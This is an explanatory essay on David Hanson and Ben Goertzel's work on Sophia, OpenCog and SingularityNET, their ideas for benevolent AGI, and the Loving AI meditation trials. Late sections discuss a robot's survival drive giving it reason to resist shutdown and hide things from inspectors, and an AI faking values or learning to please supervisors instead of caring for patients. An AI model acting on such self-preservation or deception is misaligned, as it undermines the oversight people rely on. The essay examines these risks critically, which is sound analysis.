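# David Hanson and Ben Goertzel: their collaboration on AGI, OpenCog and SingularityNET

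## Who Hanson and Goertzel are and how they came to work together

David Hanson is an American sculptor and roboticist who founded Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that makes the humanlike robot Sophia. Ben Goertzel is a mathematician and AI researcher who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and reason at or above human level across the full range of tasks people can do. For several years Goertzel ran the software side of Hanson's company. In 2017 the two men and a third partner founded SingularityNET, a marketplace where AI programs offer services to people and to one another. It runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep so that no single owner controls it.

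Hanson's work is based on embodiment, which means giving an AI a body with sensors and movement so that it can interact with the world and with people. Goertzel's largest project is OpenCog, an open-source software framework for AGI that combines logical reasoning, learning, attention and motivation using a shared store of knowledge. He started it in 2008, and he and SingularityNET are now developing a rebuilt version, OpenCog Hyperon.

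### Hanson and Sophia

Hanson came to robots through art. In an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization (Jewell, 2018), he said that he studied some computer science while programming robots, built his first humanoid in the early 1990s and then took a degree in film, animation and video with a focus on AI-based narrative. He worked as a professional sculptor before moving to Disney Imagineering, the division that designs Disney's theme parks, where he was a sculptor and technical consultant in robotics, according to The Org's *David Hanson*. He then entered an interdisciplinary PhD programme.

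Many of his early robots were modeled on real people. One with Albert Einstein's face debuted at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November 2005. In 2010 the company introduced BINA48, a bust of Bina Rothblatt that Martine Rothblatt commissioned, with motors under a rubbery artificial skin. Wikiwand's *Hanson Robotics* lists both robots. Hanson also built a robot of the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick and small toy robots that looked like his own son Zeno.

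Hanson Robotics first switched on its robot Sophia in 2016. Sophia became famous in October 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted the robot citizenship. Segarra (2019), in *Hanson Robotics Names Jeanne Lim As CEO*, dismissed this as a PR stunt. The face is the main technical achievement. Hanson told Jewell that the skin, the mechanics and the software for realistic expressions had taken around eight years to develop, and that the face simulated all the major facial muscles. He also said the hands could deal a hand of baccarat in 18 seconds with over 99 percent accuracy, and that legs from Rainbow Robotics could carry the robot for up to two hours on a smooth, flat surface.

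He was more guarded about Sophia's mind. He said the software gave the robot "rudimentary understanding" in conversation, but making it respond intelligently enough for people to feel an empathetic connection was still an unsolved problem. In a 2020 interview, *Sophia is not AGI* (AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman), Goertzel said more bluntly that the robot had a lot of AI in it but no AGI.

In 2018 Hanson Robotics had around 50 employees and earned money by renting, leasing and maintaining robots. Jeanne Lim, who became chief executive the following January, told Segarra that Sophia was a media personality, "almost like a concept car", and not for sale. The company planned to use Sophia's fame to sell other products, including Sage, a customizable robot for jobs such as airport check-in, and Little Sophia, a $159 toy for children.

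### Goertzel and artificial general intelligence

Goertzel was born in Rio de Janeiro to American parents. According to the chronology on his website, he left high school after tenth grade to start university at 15, and finished a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989. He taught mathematics in Las Vegas and computer science in New Zealand, then held a research fellowship in cognitive science in Perth.

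In the full Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Ben Goertzel* (2020), Goertzel traced his interest in thinking machines to an episode of *Star Trek* he saw at about age three, in which the crew disable a robot by presenting it with a logical paradox. He thought the screenwriters had misunderstood intelligence, because a clever machine should be able to get past a paradox if a human brain can. At about 12, he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and learned that people at universities were working on such questions.

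In 1997 Goertzel left academia and started a company in New York, Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind. It aimed to build a truly intelligent system and support itself by selling the components. The company closed in 2001, and he lost what he calls his "paper millions". He then founded Novamente to continue the AI work and Biomind to apply it to biological data. In the mid-2000s he began building a research community around AGI through a conference series and several edited books. Springer describes one of these books, *Artificial General Intelligence*, as the first devoted exclusively to the subject, and a SoCal Linux Expo speaker biography credits him with introducing the modern use of the term.

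There is still no agreed test for AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society, a research association whose board Goertzel chairs, replied with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. One result in the paper shows how much such choices can affect the outcome. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI agent in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% under the organizers' standard set-up and 99.9% when an adapter preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

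Goertzel had tried putting AI into bodies before he worked with Hanson. As a professor in the 1990s, he ran small neural networks on robots that he compares to overturned salad bowls. In 2009 he began a project at Xiamen University in China that used OpenCog to control a humanoid robot, and a year later he started another with Hong Kong Polytechnic University to control characters in games.

### From a futurist conference to Hong Kong

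Most of what is known about how the partnership began comes from Goertzel's account to Fridman in 2020. The two met in "maybe 2007 or something", at a futurist conference where both were speaking. They shared a passion for AGI and a devotion to Philip K. Dick. Goertzel valued Dick's conviction that love and compassion persist even where reality may be a simulation or a dream, and Hanson had built a robot likeness of Dick. They also found that they both wanted to create a benevolent machine intelligence, though Goertzel was looking for an abstract algorithm while Hanson wanted a machine that could look a person in the eye.

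For some years they talked only occasionally. In 2011 Goertzel took an apartment in Hong Kong, mainly, he says, because of a woman from mainland China, whom he married the next year. He was also doing research with Gino Yu at the Polytechnic University and had a new company, Aidyia, that used machine learning to predict stock prices. He was increasingly interested in the electronics factories of Shenzhen, just across the border, which Hanson was exploring too. Goertzel invited Hanson to give a talk at the university and introduced him to local investors, whose money allowed Hanson to move his company to Hong Kong.

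The date of that move is unclear. Hanson told Jewell in September 2018 that business had taken off four years earlier, when investors began to take robotics seriously. In January 2019, Segarra described Hanson Robotics as four years old. That can only refer to the Hong Kong operation, because Hanson's robots had been appearing in public since 2005.

The two men were already working together by then. Goertzel told Fridman that he was not closely involved when Hanson first arrived, because he was busy with the trading project and his own AGI research. He said he became more involved gradually, as he thought about how to make the robots smarter. 33rd Square's *Ben Goertzel At TEDx Hong Kong* (February 2013) reported that he was now working with Hanson Robotics.

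The work first became a formal project under a government grant titled "Software Enabling Toy Robots to Learn, Communicate, Emotionally Bond and Display Individual Personalities", which ran from 2013 to 2014 and paid six programmers to develop OpenCog for robots and other embodied systems. Yu was the principal investigator. Goertzel was the lead corporate sponsor and helped direct the research, according to his own note in *Gino Yu and Ben Goertzel are/were Collaborators*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of ties between people and organizations. Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Fund provided 90% of the money and Goertzel's company Novamente the other 10%. Hanson's side contributed two humanoid robots, according to LittleSis' *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*.

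By October 2014, the teams had made a talking robot called Zoidstein by putting an Einstein head on one of Hanson's Zeno prototypes (33rd Square, *Making Progress Toward Genius Machines*, 2014). OpenCog did not yet supply the understanding behind the robot's speech, but the developers hoped to demonstrate that in 2015.

Hanson and Goertzel had overlapping but different interests. Goertzel says Hanson wanted his robots to be a platform to which any researcher could connect an AI program, and was more enthusiastic than Goertzel about approaches that borrow from biology. Hanson liked OpenCog, but Goertzel says "it's my thing. It's not his." Goertzel saw Sophia as a way to show AI to very large numbers of people in an emotionally compelling form. The two sometimes disagreed about how to present the robot to the public. Goertzel says he pressed the company to be more open about how Sophia worked,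 and that Hanson did not much resist. Hanson thought people would not care, because they wanted the illusion.

An experiment with the Dick robot in Austin, Texas, had given them some reason to think so. People talked with the robot while Goertzel's friend Stefan Bugaj operated it from another room. Even after the team took them to see Bugaj at the controls, they still insisted that they had been talking to Dick.

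### Chief scientist, then adviser

Goertzel says that he was chief scientist and head of software at Hanson Robotics "for a few years". It is unclear when he started. The short biography on his website, labelled "current as of mid-2011", already gives him the title, but that is hard to reconcile with his memory of keeping some distance when Hanson first came to Hong Kong. The chronology on the same page runs to 2013, so he may have revised the text without changing the label. The evidence is firmer for March 2016, when the Boao Forum's conference biography, *Ben GOERTZEL* (2016), listed him as chief scientist of both Hanson Robotics and Aidyia.

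The end of Goertzel's appointment is easier to date. On April 11, 2019, Hanson Robotics (2019) announced that Amit Kumar Pandey, a roboticist from SoftBank Robotics Europe, had become its chief technology officer and chief science officer with immediate effect. The company added that "Ben Goertzel Ph.D. will move into the role as Chief Science Advisor." Two biographies place the end of his time in the senior post within weeks of the announcement. The Next Web's *All Articles By Ben Goertzel and Alexey Potapov* gives early 2019, and The Org's *Ben Goertzel* gives March of that year.

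Goertzel had probably shifted his attention to SingularityNET well before his title at Hanson Robotics changed. The Org dates his start as SingularityNET's chief executive to June 2017, and he told Fridman that he stepped back from Hanson Robotics when he got deeply into blockchain work and co-founded the network. He therefore held both posts for nearly two years. In the September 2018 interview with Jewell, Hanson still called him "Hanson Robotics' chief scientist" and named Simone Giacomelli, a blockchain expert, as SingularityNET's third founder. An undated Milken Institute biography also lists Goertzel in both posts.

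Some sources also kept calling Goertzel chief scientist after he had left that job. Fridman introduced him that way in 2020, more than a year after the company's announcement, and TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from after his move to the Seattle area in 2020, still uses the title. Crowdsourcing Week's undated *Dr. Ben Goertzel* gives his newer title, Chief Science Advisor, and adds that he had led the team developing Sophia's AI software for several years. It is not clear how long he remained an adviser, but he continued to work with Hanson Robotics. He told Fridman in 2020 that he had been talking with the company about medical robots, and TWIML lists him as chief AI scientist of Awakening Health, where he led the team building the mind of Grace, a robot it describes as Sophia's "little sister".

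Hanson was chief executive when Jewell interviewed him in September 2018. Lim took over in January 2019 and still held the post that April. Later profiles, such as Coruzant's *Dr. David Hanson*, describe Hanson as chief executive again, but they are undated, so it is uncertain when he returned.

### The two men in 2025 and 2026

Hanson still works on humanlike robots. *Sentience Quest* (Hanson, Varcoe and colleagues, 2025), a May 2025 paper on embodied AGI, lists him first among its ten authors, who do not include Goertzel. Hanson Robotics is still based in Hong Kong, and Sophia still performs. On April 29, 2026, the robot sang three songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra at a concert for the university's 70th anniversary (Ho, 2026, *Meet Sophia the singing robot*).

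Goertzel is chief executive of SingularityNET and of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a group of projects working on decentralized AI. The programme for the 2026 SoCal Linux Expo lists him under both titles, and his talk there was about how to keep any single corporation or state from capturing AGI. According to CoinDesk's *Ben Goertzel*, he also leads the OpenCog Foundation and the company TrueAGI, and was previously chief scientist of Hanson Robotics. The AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* lists him as chair. There is no known joint work or appearance by the two men from 2025 or 2026.

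## How each man thinks machines could be made benevolent

Hanson and Goertzel both want superintelligent machines that treat people well, and both think a machine has to learn this by spending time with people. Hanson's main concern was the machine's relationship with people, who he thought had to be able to love it, so it needed a face and a body. Goertzel was more concerned with how software could learn something as complicated as human values.

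### Hanson's case for a face and a body

In an interview on AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman, Goertzel described Hanson's aim as "computational compassion", meaning that people would come to love a machine that met their gaze, and it would love them back.

Hanson told Jewell in 2018 that most human messages are visual, unconscious and informal, so a robot that can make and read facial expressions has access to much more of what people communicate. He also said that people find it easier to feel empathy for a machine with a humanlike face. He thought this would be essential once machines became superintelligent, because people would need a relationship with them based on "mutual respect and trust".

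The body was meant to help the machine develop. Hanson told Jewell that robots simulating the whole human organism could learn and evolve "much like babies do". He thinks creativity and deep intelligence are probably emergent, meaning they appear when the conditions in a system are right, without anyone designing them directly. He copies humans because they are the best example of general intelligence anyone knows of.

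He thought designers would have to "wire the system" to care about the long-term survival of humans and other life, and then teach it, because he did not expect good values to emerge unaided. Otherwise, he said, AI might become dangerous. *Robot Developer Warns Artificial Intelligence Developments Could Lead to Catastrophe* (Pressman, 2017) reports a similar warning from the year before, when he told a conference in Guangzhou that superintelligent machines were coming and might or might not be friendly. In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, he said that human ethics comes from imagining consequences and wanting to do right by people, as well as from rules, so he thinks an ethical machine would need imagination.

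Hanson also wanted AI to change people's desires. He told Jewell it should activate "a dopamine-reward cycle in people" so that they would seek truth, creativity and the greater good. This part of the plan is worrying because an AI that could train human desires would have great power over people even if its aims were good, and Hanson did not say who would keep it in check.

In 2025 Hanson and colleagues argued more fully for machines that care. They said that an AI that only optimizes an objective, without feeling consequences or having social drives, might be unpredictable, indifferent to people or harmful by accident. They drew on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that emotions and bodily states guide human decisions. If he is right, an AI with no body or emotions lacks something that helps people choose well.

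Their design follows three principles, "Live/Love/Learn", and its proposed drives include survival, social bonding and curiosity. "Live" means the machine keeps itself running, adapts to change and pursues its own goals over long periods. "Love" covers reading social cues, cooperating, modelling what others think and "potentially aligning with human values". "Learn" means the machine's motives, as well as its skills, develop with experience.

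It is hard to see how this would make a machine kind, since people have drives and emotions and can still be cruel. The kindness would have to come mainly from "love", but the authors say only that love might bring the machine's values into line with human ones. Their abstract also mentions an "information-centric ethics" called the "SuperGood" principle, meant to guide both developers and AI systems, but they never explain what it requires. They acknowledge that current and near-term prototypes are unlikely to have any real subjective awareness, so their argument is about machines that nobody has built yet.

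### Goertzel's case for learning values through caring work

When Goertzel met Hanson, he was looking for an abstract algorithm meant to let a system internalize human values. The system would have to learn them because nobody can write them all down. He told Schmidt in *Living with Super-Intelligent Robots* that there is no "codified list of the top 50 human values".

Goertzel also doubts that anyone can prove in advance that an AGI will be safe. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Pitt argued that a proof would need major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. They aimed instead to make a good outcome significantly more likely than not.

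One of Goertzel and Pitt's nine suggestions was to teach ethics in stages. An AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers will learn little from a lesson on the abstract nature of justice. It should start with everyday situations in which a teacher rewards or reproaches it and explains why, and it should see the teacher follow the same principles. They planned to do this in a game world, where human players would teach characters controlled by OpenCog. The software would start with a bias toward seeking the teacher's approval.

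By 2020 Goertzel was describing the same idea in terms of robots. He told Fridman that the best way to bias AGI toward benevolence was to fill it with love and compassion, as parents do with their children. Children learn what kindness is by doing kind things alongside adults, and he thought an AI that did caring work with people could likewise pick up an intuitive sense of compassion and generalize from it as it became more intelligent. He suggested that early AGIs should work as home helpers, teaching assistants and nurses. The Loving AI meditation trials with Sophia were a small start. He told Schmidt that he hoped to build a million simpler robots like her to gather data from such encounters.

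Goertzel had already published a theory of the stages of ethical development in AGI in 2008, about a year after he thinks he met Hanson, so Hanson did not simply win him over. Hanson seems to have added a robot that people would want to have around.

Goertzel thought ordinary human values would not be good enough for a superhuman AI. He told Schmidt that people kill off almost all the inferior species and keep a few in zoos, and that an AI with the same values might do that to us. He thought it would need "super-benevolence" of the kind found in a few people, such as Gandhi, so he wanted early AGIs to spend their time with doctors, nurses and social workers.

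He has never claimed this would guarantee a good result. He told Fridman he was an optimist by nature but had to give a "non-zero probability" to very bad outcomes. In his view, people cannot know what a mind ten times as smart as theirs will do, just as his dog cannot predict what he will do tomorrow.

### Goertzel's view in 2025 and 2026

Goertzel still thinks that catastrophe is possible but unlikely. In October 2025 he wrote *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s and once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute. Goertzel agrees with them that nobody can rule out human extinction, but rejects their conclusion that AGI will cause it. He says that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about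 people, but that nobody will build AGI that way. He expects developers to create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and with the purpose of serving at least some humans. He thinks the results will depend on how developers design these systems, who owns them and what work they do early on.

He also argues that intelligence and compassion tend to go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also show more warmth, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. In a later debate with Shapira, he said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty". The comparison with animals is weak evidence because it covers only species that evolved on Earth, and his remark to Schmidt about zoos shows how badly the most intelligent of them can treat the rest.

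His other example is large language models, whose behavior developers can influence through training. This suggests that machines can learn values to some extent, but it gives little support to Hanson's argument that embodiment matters, because these models learned without a face, a body or a job in a hospital.

Goertzel's emphasis changed in 2026. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he distinguishes two meanings of "alignment". One is an AI that shares human goals, and the other is an AI that never does anything horrible to humans, whatever it wants. He calls the second "acatastrophe" and thinks it should come first. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it will care for people. Goertzel says this makes human survival depend on solving the hardest version of the problem, and that "precisely-human-like affection" should not be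 the core approach. He would start with an architecture that lets people observe the system's reasoning, audit its changes to itself and share control of it, and that prevents anyone from breaking off a working copy for private use.

In 2020 he called love and compassion the best way to influence AGI. He still plans to use OpenCog Hyperon in education and healthcare so that it learns how to benefit people. But he now treats this caring work as one safeguard among several, and no longer relies on it to prevent the worst outcomes.

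### Where the two men differ

Hanson is more enthusiastic about biology than Goertzel, as the Sentience Quest paper shows. It cites as an inspiration the paramecium, a single-celled organism that pursues goals without a nervous system, and expresses the hope of adding detailed simulations of human physiology. Goertzel works mainly with mathematics, including a system he invented that combines logic with probability. Hanson's Sentience Quest software uses large language models and a rules engine instead of Goertzel's OpenCog.

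Hanson and Goertzel also differ on how closely a machine's motives should resemble a person's. Hanson wants drives and emotions modeled on living things. Goertzel and Pitt recommended moving away from the human pattern, because people are not consistently ethical and often abuse power when nobody is watching, and because nobody knows how human motives would work in a far more intelligent mind. They preferred to give an AGI a few explicit and stable top-level goals. The difference was smaller in practice, since OpenCog's game characters had drives for energy, certainty and company, taken from a psychological theory of motivation.

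Sophia's role as a public character caused a more practical problem. Goertzel told Fridman that for a robotics project aimed at AGI, he would build a "robo toddler" that learned about what it was seeing. Its words would then be grounded in experience, so it would connect the word "cup", for example, to cups it had handled. Sophia had to talk fluently about sports, the weather or whatever conference she was attending, with no experience of most of it. Her developers therefore had to rely on hand-written rules, which Goertzel said pushed the work "a bit away from AGI".

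This also affects the plan for teaching values. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a machine to learn about sharing before it discussed justice, but Sophia had to discuss any topic from the start. A robot does not learn kindness by reciting kind words that it doesn't connect to anything. Hanson's comment about babies suggests that he would agree in principle with teaching a machine like a toddler, but a machine at that stage could not have done Sophia's job.

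### How far the comparison with children holds

Hanson has called himself "sort of a 'jealous father'" to Sophia, according to UN News' *A robot’s ‘father’ discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017). The idea of raising a machine is much older than Sophia. *Formal Raising* (2026) recounts that the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed building a childlike program and educating it. He also noted that an adult mind depends on its initial state, its education and its other experience.

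Children are born with social instincts that robots lack. Babies seek out faces and become attached to their caregivers before anyone teaches them to. Goertzel and Pitt accept much of this point. They say that human empathy is rooted in touch between parents and infants and in the way people synchronize their breathing, and that a metal and plastic robot has neither. They propose building in explicit goals, while Hanson proposes wiring in values and a drive for social bonding. These are sensible replies, but engineers must again decide which values to put in and how to express them, which is the problem that teaching was supposed to solve.

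Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) also recommends teaching AGI values in stages, comparing this to the way owners house-train dogs and cats early, before their behavior becomes too complex. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, so puppies are born with instincts that an AGI would lack. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) suggests making up for the missing instincts by having a network learn care first and then fixing it in place, so that later rewards cannot wear it away.

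Even if the teaching seems to work, a machine may only be displaying affection. Goertzel's best answer is his Value Learning Thesis, set out in a 2015 essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and in the journal article *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. Suppose people teach a system human values, consistently and thoroughly, through real interactions, while it grows from below human intelligence to the human level. Suppose also that it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks such a system would very likely come to hold the values for real, because faking them would be harder. A liar has to keep track of more and more lies, and people who live long in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He adds that a system might learn values more accurately if it used the same machinery to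 run its own mind and to simulate other people's.

The argument is plausible for deliberate deception, though Goertzel offers no experiment to support it, and it would not apply to an AGI with plenty of computing power. It also does not cover an AGI that learns the wrong goal without intending to deceive anyone. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in explaining Yudkowsky's views, gives evolution as an example. Natural selection favored people who had many children, but it gave them a desire for sex, and birth control later let them have sex without having children. A robot nurse might similarly learn to please its supervisors instead of caring for patients, as they intended. Limited computing power could make this more likely, since pleasing people may be simpler to learn. The approval-seeking goal in Goertzel and Pitt's plan carries the same risk.

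Goertzel also defends robots that only seem to care. He told Fridman that a patient with a fever may respond better to a robot with a warm face, even after hearing that the robot does not fully understand. He thinks it would be wrong to use the same face to cheat people out of their money. This is a reasonable defense of a nursing robot, but it does not show that a robot will become benevolent by acting as if it cares.

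Goertzel's companion idea for machines beyond the human level is the Value Evolution Thesis. If an AGI with human values improves itself carefully, checking each change and undoing bad ones, he expects it to develop into much the same range of minds as humans would if they upgraded their own brains in the same way. He accepts that those minds might have values that seem outrageous or incomprehensible today.

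The drive to survive is a problem mainly for Hanson. A robot that wants to keep running has a reason to resist being switched off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals are. Goertzel disputed this in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), saying that the argument holds for separate AIs competing for resources but may fail for a network of minds that are less distinct from one another. His objection does not help Hanson and his co-authors, who want to give machines this drive deliberately. They describe a machine that could reprogram itself and survive "in the wild".

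Goertzel and Pitt give the best reply, writing that social demands must temper a machine's demand for energy, perhaps with a ranking of which matters more. Hanson's "Love" principle could temper that demand, but his paper has no such ranking and no rule for what a robot should do when someone tells it to shut down. Hanson and his coauthors acknowledge concerns about safety and control, and propose a working group to develop safety protocols before the technology reaches critical thresholds.

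If AGI is like a child, human oversight is harder to justify. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) draws on the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik to argue that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing independence rather than aiming at a fixed result. Parents expect to lose control of their children eventually, and Goertzel seems comfortable with losing control of AGI. When people talk about controlling it, he likes to quote a late friend: "Relax! Nothing is under control!" He would rather rely on people's ability to inspect the system and help govern it. But a strong drive to survive would be a problem there too, because it would give the machine a reason to hide things from its inspectors.

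## What OpenCog did in Sophia and what the trials showed

OpenCog controlled Sophia only some of the time. Goertzel wrote in 2018 that the team had used three systems to run the robot and most of its public appearances had relied on the two simpler ones. OpenCog's main uses on Hanson's robots were demonstrations in 2016 and a 2018 study in which Sophia guided people through meditation.

### Three ways to run the robot

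The simplest system was a timeline editor, which played back lines written by a person. The team used it for speeches, and sometimes for interviews when the journalist had sent questions beforehand. The second was a chatbot that chose from a large stock of template replies according to context, and occasionally took a reply from an online source or generated one statistically. The third was OpenCog, which Goertzel said was still mostly at the research stage.

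With the timeline editor, a writer who knows that an interviewer will ask Sophia "Do you like meat?" types the answer in advance. According to Quartz, people gave Sophia its lines for its appearances with the talk show host Jimmy Fallon and at the United Nations, though the robot might work out the right moment to speak.

When Sophia uses the chatbot, speech recognition software turns the question into text, and the chatbot searches for a rule that fits. Sophia's developers used ChatScript, a language for writing such rules, and the meat question comes from the ChatScript manual. The manual's rule applies only to questions, searches for the words "you like meat" in that order, and gives the reply "I do," which requires no understanding of what meat is. A synthetic voice then speaks the reply, and animation software moves the face in time with it (Hanson, Imran and colleagues, 2020, *A Neuro-Symbolic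 Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot*).

OpenCog also receives the question as text, and the reply may still be one that somebody wrote. But OpenCog can consider more when choosing the reply, such as the person's facial expression and which of the system's goals is most pressing. If Sophia is supposed to be starting a meditation exercise, for example, it might answer briefly and go back to the exercise.

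On AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman, Goertzel said he could tell which system Sophia was using after half an hour of conversation, but not after three or four minutes. Someone watching a short television interview would therefore have little chance of identifying the system.

Thomas Riccio, a theatre director who was Hanson Robotics' creative director from 2018 to early 2019, writes in *Sophia Robot* (2021) that people scripted 90% of Sophia's events at first. Later the robot could switch between script and chatbot, or hold a whole conversation as a chatbot. For a graduation speech at the Rhode Island School of Design, Riccio rehearsed Sophia with the school's president. In the script, Sophia asked when it could enroll and said it would start with drawing classes.

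Goertzel says he and Hanson tended to dislike the scripted approach and preferred to appear with Sophia when they could not predict what it would say next.

### The parts of OpenCog that the team tried

In 2016 the team showed Han, another of Hanson's robots, working through simple syllogisms. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements. For example, if all birds have wings and a robin is a bird, then a robin has wings. The reasoning came from Probabilistic Logic Networks, the part of OpenCog that attaches probabilities to statements so that it can also reason from ones that are only likely to be true. Goertzel called the logic "trivial" and said the demonstration was mostly an early exercise in getting the systems to work together.

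Sophia also held a conversation through OpenCog at that year's AGI conference. The team had connected OpenCog's dialogue system to statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels, and these models produced most of the dialogue. The demonstration showed that OpenCog could run a talking robot, but not that OpenCog understood the conversation.

OpenPsi, the part of OpenCog that handles motivation and emotion, grew out of the work of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and the AI researcher Joscha Bach. Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues explain how it chose what Sophia did in the meditation study in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*. Each goal has an "urge level", a number for how much it matters at that moment. Each rule has the form "Context + Action → Goal Satisfaction", meaning that an action will serve a particular goal in a particular situation.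 OpenPsi picks the action that best serves the most urgent goals. In the study, a goal was usually to get through some part of the conversation, and the possible actions were Sophia's replies and facial expressions. If a participant sounded reluctant to do an exercise, OpenPsi could give that part of the conversation less weight.

Emotion in this model is a change in how the system perceives, thinks and acts. Such a change can make a robot behave differently when things go badly, but it is not evidence that the robot feels anything.

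The third part, Ghost, is a dialogue engine. It can run ChatScript rules, respond to what the cameras see and control the robot's movements. For the meditation study it held a library of words, phrases, sounds and facial movements that people had prepared. Mossbridge and colleagues call this combination "relatively simple rule-based AI". Moving from ChatScript to OpenCog let Sophia choose its lines more flexibly, but people still wrote them.

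Goertzel says the parts were simple on purpose. He was following a method software engineers call a "walking skeleton", in which they build a crude version of every part, connect them all, and then improve each one within the working system. Sophia therefore had basic vision, hearing, memory and learning.

This was a sensible way to start, because the robot's problems often came from the connections. Glare interfered with the cameras. The speech recognition of the time could not handle Hong Kong accents, so the dialogue software often received the wrong words and Sophia sounded stupid. But the method could produce an intelligent robot only if the team later replaced the crude parts with good ones. OpenCog was not stable enough to control Sophia in real time until 2018, after years of work. Goertzel then planned to add more reasoning and language generation based on grammar the software had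 learned by itself. He stepped down as chief scientist within about a year.

### The Loving AI trials

The Loving AI project tested whether a conversation with Sophia could make people feel more loving. Its pilot took place in Hong Kong in September 2017, with ten participants. Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues (2017) report in *Loving AI* that each person spent 10 to 15 minutes with the robot, which talked about awareness and led exercises in meditation and relaxation. Participants filled in questionnaires on love, mood and resilience before and after, and wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat.

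On average, participants reported more loving feelings afterwards, especially towards robots, and a more pleasant mood. They did not report feeling more or less alert or worked up. Their hearts beat more slowly. One man had written "AI IS FAKE" on his form and said at the end that he felt disconnected from Sophia, but his heart also slowed and his love score rose.

The slower heartbeat is hard to attribute to the robot. Most people's hearts slow when they sit quietly and breathe deeply, and these participants may have been a little nervous at the start, when strangers were fitting them with a monitor. The researchers had no control group, such as people who followed the same exercises from a recording. They called their results "preliminary and inconclusive".

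The questionnaires have a similar weakness. The researchers were glad that arousal did not change, because they would have suspected people of trying to please them if every answer had improved. But someone who is asked about love and then talks to a robot designed to be loving can easily guess which answers matter.

The most striking session was one man's, in which Sophia malfunctioned. It was supposed to give its next instruction after a set pause, but it said nothing for eight minutes. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, looked through the window in the door and saw the man sitting serenely with his eyes closed. Sophia's eyes were closed too, because the team had programmed it the night before to copy people's blinks. The man later described a transcendent experience, and Monroe suspected that it might have been less profound without the malfunction.

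OpenCog probably contributed little to the pilot. The pilot paper names it, alongside ChatScript, as a source of the robot's "underlying intelligence", but says that some of the new OpenCog work would be used only in later studies. Goertzel wrote the following year that the pilot had used "a relatively simple chat-bot type control script", which worked because Sophia's task was so narrow.

Mossbridge and colleagues published fuller results from two experiments at a workshop in 2018. The first used ChatScript and began in September 2017 at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Its 26 participants may include the ten from the pilot. Participants' love, unconditional love and pleasant mood all rose by more than chance would easily explain. The variation in their heartbeats also increased, which the researchers took as a sign of less mental effort.

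The second experiment, at Sofia University in California in June 2018, used OpenPsi and Ghost. A neural network also classified each participant's expression as one of seven emotional states, and Sophia matched it about two seconds later. The network was right about 63% of the time when its developers tested it. The 35 participants talked for 25 minutes with the robot, with an animated Sophia on a laptop, or with a voice from a laptop with a blank screen. Love and unconditional love rose again, but the improvement in mood was small enough to be due to chance.

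OpenCog did not clearly improve the results, and mood rose significantly only in the experiment without it. Comparing the two experiments is not a fair test of OpenCog, because they also differed in length, participants and how Sophia copied expressions.

The voice-only group is the closest thing to a control group. Its love scores stayed flat, while unconditional love rose in the robot group and, less certainly, in the group with the animated face. Mossbridge and colleagues concluded that the technology itself caused the effect, rather than participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But each group had only about a dozen people, and the researchers analyzed each group separately without reporting whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain. The study also had no group that did the exercises with a human teacher.

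If the difference is real, it supports part of Hanson's argument for humanlike robots. A face seems to help people feel a connection, but a face on a laptop may help nearly as much as a robot does.

The trials also did not test Goertzel's hope that AI would learn compassion from caring work. The researchers measured changes in the people, not whether the software had learned anything about caring for them.

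### An attempt to measure integrated information

The team also used a meditation session to study what was happening inside OpenCog. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together carry information beyond what they carry separately. He calls the amount of this integrated information Phi. In work for a 2019 symposium, Iklé, Goertzel and colleagues estimated Phi for OpenCog (*Using Tononi Phi to Measure Consciousness of a Cognitive System While Reading*, 2018).

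OpenCog stores knowledge as a network of items called Atoms. Each Atom has a short-term importance score, which rises when the Atom is useful for the system's current goals. The researchers recorded how the scores changed among the Atoms OpenCog treated as most important, and calculated Phi from those changes.

In their first experiment, OpenCog read short articles about insects and then about poison. Phi jumped when the system's attention spread to the idea of insecticide. In the second, OpenCog controlled Sophia during part of a guided meditation. Thousands of Atoms passed through the system's attention, too many to calculate Phi directly, so the researchers first reduced the data to three combined signals. Phi was higher while Sophia was talking than while it watched the person meditate.

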